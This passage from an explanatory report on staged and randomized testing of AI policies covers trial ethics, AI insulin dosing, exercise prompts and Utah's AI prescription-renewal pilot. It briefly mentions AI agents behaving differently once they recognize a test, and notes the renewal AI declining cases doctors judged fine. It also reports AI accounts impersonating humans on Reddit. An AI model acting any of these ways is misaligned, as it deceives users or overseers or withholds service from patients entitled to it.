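| No refunds | 2% serious complaints | 2% serious complaints |
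| Refunds allowed | 6% serious complaints | 6% serious complaints |

In this invented result, refunds cause the problem and the company can safely consider less review. If it had made both changes in every case, it would have seen complaints rise from 2% to 6% without knowing why. With this design, it could also find a problem that appears only when both changes are present. But with 250 cases on each side, it would detect a difference of this size only about 60% of the time, so it can use a clear result but should collect more cases if the result is unclear. It should also try only combinations it is willing to use on customers, and keep the hard limits in place in all four groups.

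An even split between the old and new policies gives the most precise comparison for a given number of cases, which is why the harm-budget method stops at half. Uber's schedules also stop at half unless someone chooses to go further. The move from 50% to everyone depends on whether the data so far would have been enough to detect a loss that matters. Uber's last stage has no control group, so engineers can then compare the new version only with past results.

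## When is it ethical to assign people to an unproven policy?

The most widely used standard in medicine is that researchers may randomly assign people to an unproven treatment if informed experts disagree about whether it is better than the existing one. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman called this *clinical equipoise*. This condition is harder to apply to a learned policy tested in stages, because the evidence changes from one stage to the next and nobody can list in advance everything the policy might do.

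### Disagreement among experts

An older version of the rule required each doctor in a trial to have no preference between the treatments. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) argued that almost no trial could satisfy it. Researchers propose a trial because the new treatment looks promising, so they often have a preference before the first patient enrols. If they don't, they may form one after the first pair of results, since that pair counts for as much in the final statistics as the last. One breast cancer trial failed to recruit enough patients largely because its doctors preferred one of the treatments.

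Clinical equipoise depends on the profession's opinion rather than the individual doctor's. Experts must disagree at the start, and the trial must be likely to settle the dispute if it succeeds. A doctor who prefers the new treatment, and would want it for a relative, can still take part if competent colleagues prefer the old one. Equipoise ends when no open-minded expert who has seen the results would still favour the losing option.

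The second condition rules out some trials that look harmless. If the support company tried its new policy on a hundred cases and planned nothing further, it would put a hundred customers at risk and learn almost nothing about which policy is better. The same hundred cases are easier to justify as the first step of a plan that could answer that question.

It is less clear who the experts are on a new AI policy. The developers know it best, but they gain from its release. The company could show its simulation and shadow-mode results to experienced support staff and an outside specialist, and drop the trial if they all expect customers to do worse. Experts can also object to running a test at all, as Utah's medical board did with the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

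Some ethicists, including Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, reject the requirement, arguing that researchers don't owe participants the same care that doctors owe patients (as described in Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*). Their objection is more convincing for a support company than for a doctor who enrols their own patients in an insulin trial. But a company still owes its customers competent service and should not knowingly give some of them worse service.

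### When early results settle a later question

A staged trial can begin in equipoise and lose it before the trial ends. Heynemann and colleagues discuss *seamless* cancer trials, which combine an early test of whether a drug is promising with a later comparison against standard care. The early results may convince many experts before the comparison begins. In I-SPY2, the predecessor of the breast cancer trial described earlier, a drug qualified for a larger trial once its estimated probability of success passed 85%. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* questions whether equipoise still exists at that point.

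Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, replied that each stage of a trial needs equipoise about the decision made at that stage. Experts first disagree about whether the drug deserves further development, and later about whether it is better than standard care. Researchers decide in advance what evidence is needed to move the trial from one stage to the next. Patients who continue must consent again, because the new stage tests something different.

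The threshold that Kimmelman describes fits a staged release well, because it corresponds to the gate between stages. The support company uses the first hundred cases to find out whether the new policy is safe enough to test further, and the next 1,800 to find out whether it is better than the old one.

In a SMART, equipoise can end for one decision while remaining for another. In the earlier example, among cases still unresolved after B, retrying did better than handing over by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26 points. Staff could reasonably agree to stop handing over those cases while still disagreeing about whether to open with A or B. The company would then stop randomizing the unresolved cases after B but continue randomizing the opening choice.

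An option can also become wrong for one person during the trial. A leukaemia patient who seemed a good candidate for a transplant may develop kidney problems during the first treatment, and investigators should then remove the transplant from that patient's options. So the trial can't evaluate a policy that would give such patients transplants.

In trials that add new options for years, standard care may also improve, leaving the comparison group with outdated treatment. Heynemann and colleagues ask who should confirm equipoise each time an option joins, and note that an ethics board may approve the addition as an amendment with little scrutiny. The support company would face the same question with every retrained policy.

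### Consent when nobody can list the actions

When an agent composes its own messages, a consent form can't list every possible treatment as it can in a drug trial. The form can instead describe the policy's limits, such as which decisions it makes and the largest dose or payment it can order, along with what staff check, the worst likely outcomes and how to leave the trial. The description is accurate only if the software enforces those limits.

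Researchers also have to decide when to ask for consent. Elizabeth Krakow, a cancer researcher in Seattle, designed a trial for people with newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia in which later treatments depended on how the disease responded. She concluded that each randomization needed its own consent discussion, rather than explaining every possible path at enrolment. As Relias Media reports in *Unique informed consent challenges of sequentially randomized trials*, patients would struggle to remember a conversation from weeks before, and much of the long consent form would be irrelevant to their current choice. No one could know the risks of a later treatment before seeing the effects of the earlier one.

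Consent in stages can also prevent people from gaming the trial. In a pilot SMART on PrEP, medication that prevents HIV, researchers first assigned men to motivational interviewing or to a programme with financial incentives. Those who didn't respond could enter a second randomization, which gave them another chance to be offered the incentives. According to *Motivational Enhancement Interventions to Increase Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Use in Sexual Minority Men*, the first consent covered only the first three months so that nobody would delay filling a prescription to qualify for the second stage.

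Explaining only the first stage when people enter the trial withholds information that might affect their decision to join. A reasonable compromise is to outline every stage at entry, including its most serious risks, and to discuss each stage in detail when the person reaches it. Some people will refuse the second randomization, so the results of that stage will describe only those who were willing to continue.

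*Just in time consent* describes a way to spare the comparison group a long discussion of a treatment it won't receive. Everyone agrees to the research procedures and learns that they might be selected for an experimental treatment. Only those selected hear the details and decide whether to accept. People who decline still count in their assigned group, so if 20% of the support company's selected customers declined and used the old policy, a five-point advantage would shrink to four. The trial would then need about 2,900 cases instead of 1,800.

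US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers who use identifiable data must also show that they need it in that form, and should inform people afterwards where appropriate. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. A test of two ways to explain a password reset might qualify for a waiver, but a test of an insulin policy would not. The ethics board at UCLA granted a waiver for the trials in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*.

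Review boards sometimes waive consent for reasons that have little to do with harm. According to *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, the University of Texas at Austin's board allowed an experiment with vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform without participants' consent because the researchers saw only aggregate statistics. That restriction protects privacy, which is probably the main concern with an advertisement, but it would be a poor reason to skip consent for an agent that can lock someone's account.

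The federal rules generally don't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to such tests and rarely mention them. With little effort, the support company could do better by telling customers that it is testing an AI agent, offering a human on request, and asking for explicit agreement before the agent does anything permanent.

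### People who never enrolled

A policy can harm people who are not part of the trial. A refund may come out of a stranger's account, or an agent may email a customer's colleagues. An insulin policy that causes low blood sugar in a driver endangers other people on the road. None of these people can consent, and the trial's outcome data may not include them.

The company should therefore place tighter limits on actions that affect outsiders than on those that affect only the customer who agreed to the trial. It should also count harm to outsiders in its stopping rules and give outsiders a way to complain.

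### Who watches the trial

The people running a trial have an interest in when equipoise is judged to have ended, so in medicine an independent monitoring board usually sees the results by group while the researchers do not. Freedman doubted that this solved the individual doctor's problem, and compared a doctor who agrees not to see interim results to one who never calls the laboratory for a patient's test results. Clinical equipoise gives the board the clearer task of deciding whether the results would convince the profession.

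In a drug trial, the board mainly needs data on outcomes and side effects. In a trial of an algorithm, it also needs to know whether the software is malfunctioning. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) drew on their trials of apps that learn when to encourage people to walk, brush their teeth or use less cannabis. They recommend monitoring that logs decisions, system states and errors, and can send an alert when the software behaves abnormally. Researchers should also be able to replay a logged state and get the same decision.

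The support company's board would need to know which version handled each case, how often the hard limits blocked an action and how often staff overruled the agent. It should also read the worst cases in full. If wrong refunds double in a week, the board can't tell from outcome figures alone whether the agent is making bad judgements or the payment system is supplying wrong balances.

A board that meets every few months is too slow to oversee an agent that handles thousands of cases between meetings. The software should pause the trial automatically when a harm rule is triggered, and the board should decide whether to restart it. The company could appoint a statistician, a security specialist, an experienced support manager from elsewhere and a customer representative to the board. They would need direct access to the logs, the authority to stop the trial, and pay that doesn't depend on the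 agent's release.

### The case for experiments, and why people object

If the company releases the unproven policy without a trial, it exposes all its customers to it instead of only some. It also has no comparison group, so it can't easily tell whether poor results come from the policy or from a month of difficult tickets.

People often object to testing a policy in a randomized trial but not to releasing it to everyone untested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of Pearson, an education company that randomly assigned schools to software with or without encouraging messages. Critics condemned the test, although nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so adding the messages for everyone might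 have made the product worse.

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to see how common this reaction is. In one, a hospital director wants to prevent infections with a safety checklist. People who read that every doctor would have the list on a badge gave the decision an average rating of 3.93 out of 5, and those who read that it would be on posters in every room gave it 4.35. Those who read that the director would compare badges and posters in a randomized trial gave it 2.74. The researchers found smaller gaps in six of seven other areas, including self-driving cars and retirement plans. In the four experiments where they analysed comments, 18% of people who read about a trial complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% made that complaint when the director or doctor imposed one option on everyone, even though that description didn't mention consent either.

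Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that randomly serves a dairy or a peanut dessert, though only 30% object to each dessert. So the fair comparison is between the experiment and each person's less preferred option. They estimated this for seven of the scenarios and found no aversion, as the experiments were rated 3.48 on average and the less preferred policies 3.44. They also objected to the wording of the other two scenarios. In the checklist scenario, for example, the director knowingly withholds one of two safety measures for no stated reason only in the experiment.

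Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. These results address the statistical criticism but not the one about wording. However, while 44% of participants ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

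In 2023, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis reproduced experiment aversion in a direct repeat of an earlier study, but concluded from six altered versions that it doesn't generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the new versions changed many details at once and that some measures still showed the effect. Most likely, a substantial minority dislikes some experiments as such, and the size of that minority depends heavily on how the experiments are described. All of this evidence comes from reactions to imaginary decisions.

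Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes a warning from Meyer's team that decision-makers who expect objections may run their trials in secret. Secrecy did great damage in two well-known cases.

### Facebook and Reddit

Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes an experiment by Facebook and Cornell University scientists that tested whether emotions spread through social media. For a week, they randomly assigned 700,000 users to see slightly more positive language in their feeds, slightly more negative language, or no change. Users' own posts shifted in the same direction, by at most 0.1 percentage points of the words they wrote.

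The study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. Facebook had relied on its general terms of use as consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the work fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out, but didn't retract the paper. That October, Facebook announced research training for its staff and closer internal review of studies on sensitive subjects such as emotions, but it did not commit to asking users before experimenting on them.

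Meyer and colleagues count Facebook's experiment on users' feeds among the cases where people rejected a comparison of acceptable options, since Facebook already chose which posts everyone saw. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the famous controversies involved policies that were objectionable even without an experiment. This second explanation seems to fit the Facebook case better, because few users would have wanted a policy that made their feeds gloomier.

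The second case is clearer. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another AI model had inferred personal details, such as age and political views, from the user's earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told members in April 2025.

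A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the disclosure, the university formally warned the lead researcher and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance. The researchers agreed not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

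The argument for comparing two acceptable policies does not justify this experiment, because the forum would never have accepted AI accounts impersonating abuse survivors in every discussion. A reviewer with the authority to refuse permission might have prevented the experiment.

### Who goes first

Early stages usually involve people who are easy to reach or unlikely to come to much harm. The support company starts with password resets, and might prefer customers who write in English during office hours. This sensibly limits early damage, but leaves the company with little evidence about everyone else.

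This problem has arisen in medicine with warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies widely between patients. Noy Klein and colleagues note that researchers tested dosing algorithms mainly in White and Asian patients, although genes that affect how patients respond to the drug differ between populations. Doctors then applied guidelines based on those trials to everyone.

A larger trial doesn't automatically solve this. If 10% of the company's 1,800 cases come from Spanish speakers, each policy gets about 90 of them, and the trial would miss a ten-point loss in that group about two times in three. The overall average could still look excellent. Suppose the old policy resolves 80% of cases in both languages, and the company has two candidates to replace it:

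| Policy | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 86% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Second candidate | 83% | 81% | 82.8% |

A company that looked only at the average would choose the first candidate and make service much worse for Spanish speakers. Noy Klein and colleagues propose that trials also aim for the treatment rule with the best result in whichever group does worst, which here means the second candidate. Researchers have to name the groups in advance, so this doesn't protect groups they overlook.

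Some groups can also carry more than their share of the risk. If the company always tries new policies on customers with free accounts, those customers are exposed to the early failures while paying customers get the improved version. Choosing cases at random from all low-risk tickets would spread the risk. People at higher risk can reasonably join the trial later, with closer supervision and a separate gate, but they should join before the company releases the policy to them.

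## What have staged tests of learned policies found in practice?

Tests on people suggest that an AI system can dose insulin about as well as senior doctors over five days in hospital, and that a learned policy for exercise prompts adds about 200 steps a day compared with no prompts. In Utah, doctors usually agree with an AI system that renews prescriptions, but nobody has yet measured whether its patients fare better or worse.

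### Insulin doses in hospital

RL-DITR recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). It has a simulator that predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to each dose, and a policy that learned to choose doses that do well in the simulator without straying far from what doctors had prescribed. Keeping the policy near doctors' prescriptions serves the same purpose as the AI Clinician's restriction to fairly common doses.

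The simulator's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on new patients, and by 2.3 on a separate set of records. Since the target range runs from 3.9 to 10.0, a patient with a predicted reading of 5.5 could easily turn out to have dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers therefore needed other evidence that the doses were safe, and they collected it in four stages:

| Stage | Patients | What happened to the AI's doses | Result |
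|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, a hospital that supplied training data | 40 | Experts reviewed them | Average error of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones |
| Past cases, another hospital | 45 | Experts compared them with the original doctors' doses | Experts preferred the AI's plan about 65% of the time |
| Bedside use | 20 | Doctors chose whether to use them | Doctors adopted 77.5% in the second of two reviews |
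| Single-arm trial | 16 | Doctors could reject them | Doctors adopted 90.2%, and average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

The reviews of past cases couldn't harm anyone, because the patients had already been treated. The experts didn't know which plans came from the AI, so that knowledge couldn't bias their judgments. But, as in shadow mode, nobody could see how patients would have responded to the AI's doses. The "error" in the first row is the distance from the experts' own preferred dose.

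In the single-arm trial, from June to October 2022, every patient received the AI's doses for up to five days, and a doctor confirmed the doses twice a day. Patients spent 61% of the first 24 hours in the target blood sugar range and 86% of the last 24. Time below the range stayed at just over 1%, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. With only 16 patients, though, the true rate of these episodes could be as high as 17%.

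The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. Hospital staff served the patients standard meals and measured their glucose seven times a day, which would probably have helped under any doctor. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues estimated that doctors' own adjustments would lower average glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11, and it fell by the same amount with the AI.

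### A randomized comparison with senior doctors

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a trial at three medical centres that randomly assigned 149 adults to have their insulin adjusted for five days by an AI system called iNCDSS or by senior specialists. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the specialist group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0).

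The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to six points, or about 86 more minutes a day outside the range. The interval rules out a loss of more than 39 minutes a day, so the system was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it was better. If the true gain is 2.7 points, a trial would need about 1,200 patients to detect it with 80% power.

The randomized trial ran too early to fit as the next stage for RL-DITR. It began in October 2021, a month before a Shanghai hospital installed RL-DITR, and ended in September 2022, before the 16-patient trial had finished. Both trials enrolled hospital patients with similar long-term glucose levels, but the randomized trial's abstract describes iNCDSS only as an AI-based decision support system and doesn't mention RL-DITR. Without evidence that the two systems share an algorithm, the randomized result can't be credited to RL-DITR,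 though it does make it more plausible that a system of this general kind can match specialists.

The trial found no significant difference in adverse events, but it was too small to provide much evidence about rare ones. Both trials also lasted only a few days, with patients under hospital supervision, whereas people at home eat different meals, exercise and forget doses. Wang and colleagues suggest that RL-DITR could be most useful to junior doctors and those who don't specialise in diabetes, but neither trial compared patients treated by such doctors with and without the system's help.

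### Exercise prompts

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a far larger trial called PEARL, run by Google and academic researchers. Between February and June 2024, they enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups for 60 days:

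- no prompts
- a daily prompt with a random theme and time
- a daily prompt chosen by a fixed rule, based on a survey of what kept the person from exercising
- a daily prompt chosen by a learned policy

The prompts came from the same library of about 155 messages, which covered six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise. Each prompt went out at 6 am or 3 pm, so the policy had 12 combinations of theme and time to choose from each day. It based its choice on information such as the person's age, recent steps and reactions to earlier prompts. Every week the researchers retrained the policy on results from everyone in its group and checked the new version on data they had held back.

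The group with random prompts helps show whether people walked more because the learned policy chose prompts well or because any daily reminder helps. Comparing the policy only with no prompts could not separate these two explanations.

The table shows how many more daily steps the learned policy added, relative to each person's activity before the trial:

| Learned policy compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
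|---|---|---|
| No prompts | +296 | +210 |
| Random prompts | +218 | +147 |
| Survey-based prompts | +238 | +135 |

The differences in the first month were all statistically significant, though the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. In the second month, only the difference between learned prompts and no prompts was significant. The researchers had chosen the second month for their main test and named four comparisons in advance. None of the four was significant, and they did not include learned prompts against no prompts. The 210-step gain is therefore a promising secondary result, equal to about two minutes of walking a day.

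The policy may still be better than random prompts. If its true advantage in the second month is 147 steps, a trial with this much uncertainty would detect it only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about two and a half times as many people.

It is also unclear whether the benefit fades. In Lee and colleagues' day-by-day analysis, the gap between learned prompts and no prompts narrowed by only 0.6 steps a day, which could easily be chance. They still think the benefit fades, and suggest that the policy failed to keep people interested because its reward counted only the steps in the next 24 hours. That is a plausible weakness of a policy that treats each day as a separate decision.

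PEARL also shows how misleading a single-arm trial could have been. In the first month, people with the learned policy walked 676 more steps a day than before the trial, but people with no prompts also walked 390 more. Better weather may have contributed to both increases, since many people joined in late winter or spring, and so may joining an exercise study. Without the control group, the policy's estimated effect would have been more than twice as large.

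Several problems make the results less certain:

- *Missing data.* The analysis covered only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper gives 68%). It excluded people with too little step data during the trial, and the share remaining was lower in the group with no prompts (55%) than in the group with the learned policy (59%). If people who lost interest in walking were more likely to drop out of one group, the comparison would be biased.
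- *Shared learning.* One person's response changed the prompts that others in the learned-policy group received later. Lee and colleagues warn that this can make some of their estimates look more precise than they are.
- *Unclear exploration.* The policy sometimes chose a prompt at random to keep learning. By the paper's formal definition this happened 70–80% of the time, but another remark in the same passage implies 20–30%. If most prompts were random, better use of what the policy had learned might have had a larger effect.

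The trial followed people for only two months, and 86% of those analysed were women. After a pilot phase helped them choose the algorithm, the researchers assigned a quarter of the participants to it from the start of the trial instead of raising exposure gradually. This was reasonable for a policy whose worst likely mistake is an annoying message, but it would not be for one that sets insulin doses.

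### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to do this. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

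A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about matters such as side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. But the permitted drugs include blood thinners and antidepressants, so a wrong renewal could do serious harm.

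The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
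| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 refers to total patients across all drug classes, not prescriptions, so someone who renews three medicines counts once. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases.

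The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), says the AI must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins but doesn't define what would count. So the state fixed the number of patients in advance but left the required performance to its own judgement, which makes this a weaker check than one with a stated pass mark.

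### The first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

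Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve about 72, including about two approvals that neither doctor would accept. It would withhold approval from the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. Unnecessary delays were more common than unsafe renewals, though the two errors are not equally serious.

The 97% figure makes the AI look better than it should because only the first doctor's disagreements with the AI went to a second doctor. If two doctors reviewed every case and each independently agreed with the AI 91% of the time, at least one would agree in 99% of cases, but both would agree in only 83%. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the first doctor's approvals to a second doctor.

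Doctors don't always agree with each other, so 100% agreement with the AI is not a realistic target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about routine judgements, but less so because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an outside evaluation.

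About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents. In cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

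### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or there may be a new drug interaction. Patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board.

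The state refused the next day. Officials said that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

The state's reply is a good argument against suspending phase one, but it doesn't settle the dispute about phase three, when most renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose such autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable.

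Both sides have since changed their positions somewhat. The office set up a joint working group with the board, and the state's slides list changes to the pilot, including stronger requirements on access to health records and the removal of one drug. But seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

Utah added three pilots to its programme in October 2026, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, the AI chooses a treatment the patient hasn't had before, rather than only renewing an existing one. This pilot also has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots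 (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

### What agreement with doctors can't show

Doctors in the Doctronic pilot judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, the doctor might not learn of it. Both could then approve a blood pressure drug that was causing the fainting, and their agreement would count as a success.

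In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this kind of gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. Access would help, but records can be out of date. A stronger test would have a second doctor interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes or recommendation.

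Seeing the recommendation first could also influence the reviewers. A doctor who reads many sensible renewals in a row may start approving them quickly. The insulin researchers reduced this problem in their early reviews by hiding which plans came from the AI, but Utah's reviewers knew the AI had made the decisions they were checking.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that patients benefit. Doctronic's case for the pilot is that people stop taking their medicines when renewals are difficult. Quick renewals could prevent that, but they could also replace visits at which a doctor would have noticed a problem. The agreement rate wouldn't measure either effect.

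The state also can't tell whether a low number of reported incidents is good, because it has no similar group of patients who didn't use the AI to compare with. Patients who renew through their own clinics have drug reactions too, and clinics sometimes renew prescriptions they shouldn't. Some incidents will go unreported, especially if a patient doesn't connect a fall or a hospital visit with a renewal weeks earlier.

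### Caution and comparison in the same test

| Test | People given the policy | Comparison | Main outcome | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | 20 at the bedside, then 16 in a trial | Each patient's first day | Blood glucose | No numerical threshold reported |
| iNCDSS | 75 for five days | Senior doctors | Time in target range | A margin of six points decided success, but not a next stage |
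| PEARL | 3,403 assigned for 60 days | No prompts, random prompts, survey-based prompts | Daily steps | One trial at full size, with a check of each weekly update |
| Doctronic | First 250, then 1,000 more | Doctors' opinions of the AI's decisions | Agreement | Number of patients, plus the state's judgement |

Some of the four tests used randomized groups and others raised exposure in stages, but none did both. The Doctronic test had the clearest schedule but the least informative outcome.

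A doctor could also block any dose in the 16-patient insulin trial and any renewal in Utah's first phase, so those results describe the AI and a doctor working together. In PEARL, the policy acted without anyone approving each decision, but it only chose messages about exercise. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how often an unsupervised system would make a dangerous medical decision.

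### How Utah could randomize its pilot

Utah could keep its phases and randomly assign patients within them. For example, it could offer AI renewals to half of the applicants and ask the others to use their usual clinic for six months. It could then compare how many days each group went without medicine, how many patients had a drug reaction or an emergency visit and, for some drugs, whether their blood pressure or cholesterol was under control. Researchers would have to collect these outcomes the same way for both groups, for example from pharmacy and hospital records. Otherwise, the AI's users might report more problems just because they have an easy way to do so.

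If 70% of patients normally go six months without a gap in their medicine, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. Utah's first two phases already include 1,250 patients, so the state would mainly need to recruit a comparison group of the same size. The dispute between the board and the office suggests equipoise, at least about renewals without prior review.

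The state could also test the doctor's review itself by randomizing when it happens. In phase two, the state plans to move every review from before the renewal to afterwards, but it could instead move a randomly chosen half and keep all patients on the same version of the AI. The comparison would show how much time patients save and how many unsuitable renewals the earlier review prevents. If 3% of the AI's approvals were unacceptable to both doctors, as in the first five months, about 15 of every 500 renewals reviewed afterwards would go out before a doctor objected. The state could keep reviewing all blood thinners and other high-risk drugs before renewal.

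Random assignment would be especially useful before phase three, because a small monthly sample could easily miss dangerous approvals. If the AI approved ten dangerous renewals in a month, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35%. Doctors should instead review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a random sample of the others. The analyst could then weight the sampled cases to estimate the overall error rate.

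No version of the trial at this size would settle how often the AI causes rare, serious harm. Even if 1,250 patients had no serious failures, the rule of three would only limit the rate to about one in 400, which could still mean about 250 serious failures among 100,000 patients. Utah would need to keep collecting outcomes from both groups long after it had an answer about gaps in medication.

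## Does the result still hold once the policy changes or reaches everyone?

A trial's result applies to the policy as it was during the trial, at the share of cases it handled then. The result can stop holding if the policy keeps learning, if wider use strains a limited resource, if different customers arrive, or if an AI agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

The PEARL researchers retrained their exercise policy every week, so they tested a learning procedure rather than one fixed policy. If a company froze the final version and released it, that policy would have been used for only a few days of the trial. If the company released the learning procedure instead, the procedure would learn from different people and arrive at a different policy.

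### A toothbrushing trial that learned as it ran

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. The researchers recruited 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each a toothbrush that recorded their brushing for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm randomly decided whether to send each person a prompt. The probability of sending one depended on the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had received and whether they had opened the app the day before.

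Every Sunday the algorithm updated those odds using data from everyone who had joined so far. The researchers pooled the data because each person faced only 140 decisions, too few for a separate model to learn much. In 500 later simulations of the trial, the shared model averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing per session and separate models averaged 69.4, so pooling helped very little.

The researchers also fixed backup rules in advance, so that nobody would have to improvise changes to the algorithm during the trial:

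- Each morning the system planned prompts for the next 70 days, and a phone that couldn't fetch the new plan used the last one.
- If the system couldn't make a plan, it decided each prompt by a coin toss.
- If data arrived damaged or incomplete, the system stored it but didn't learn from it.

All three rules came into use. The service went down twice, for two days each time, and phones kept using earlier plans for 23 people in the first outage and 24 in the second. A separate engineering fault, which the rules didn't prevent, ruined seven people's data.

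Afterwards, the researchers checked whether the algorithm had learned anything real. Its estimate of how much a prompt helps can drift upwards by luck and look like learning. They chose 16 situations and, for each, simulated 500 trials in which prompts made no difference in that situation. They then compared the algorithm's estimates in those trials with its estimates in the real one, and highlighted three results:

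| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
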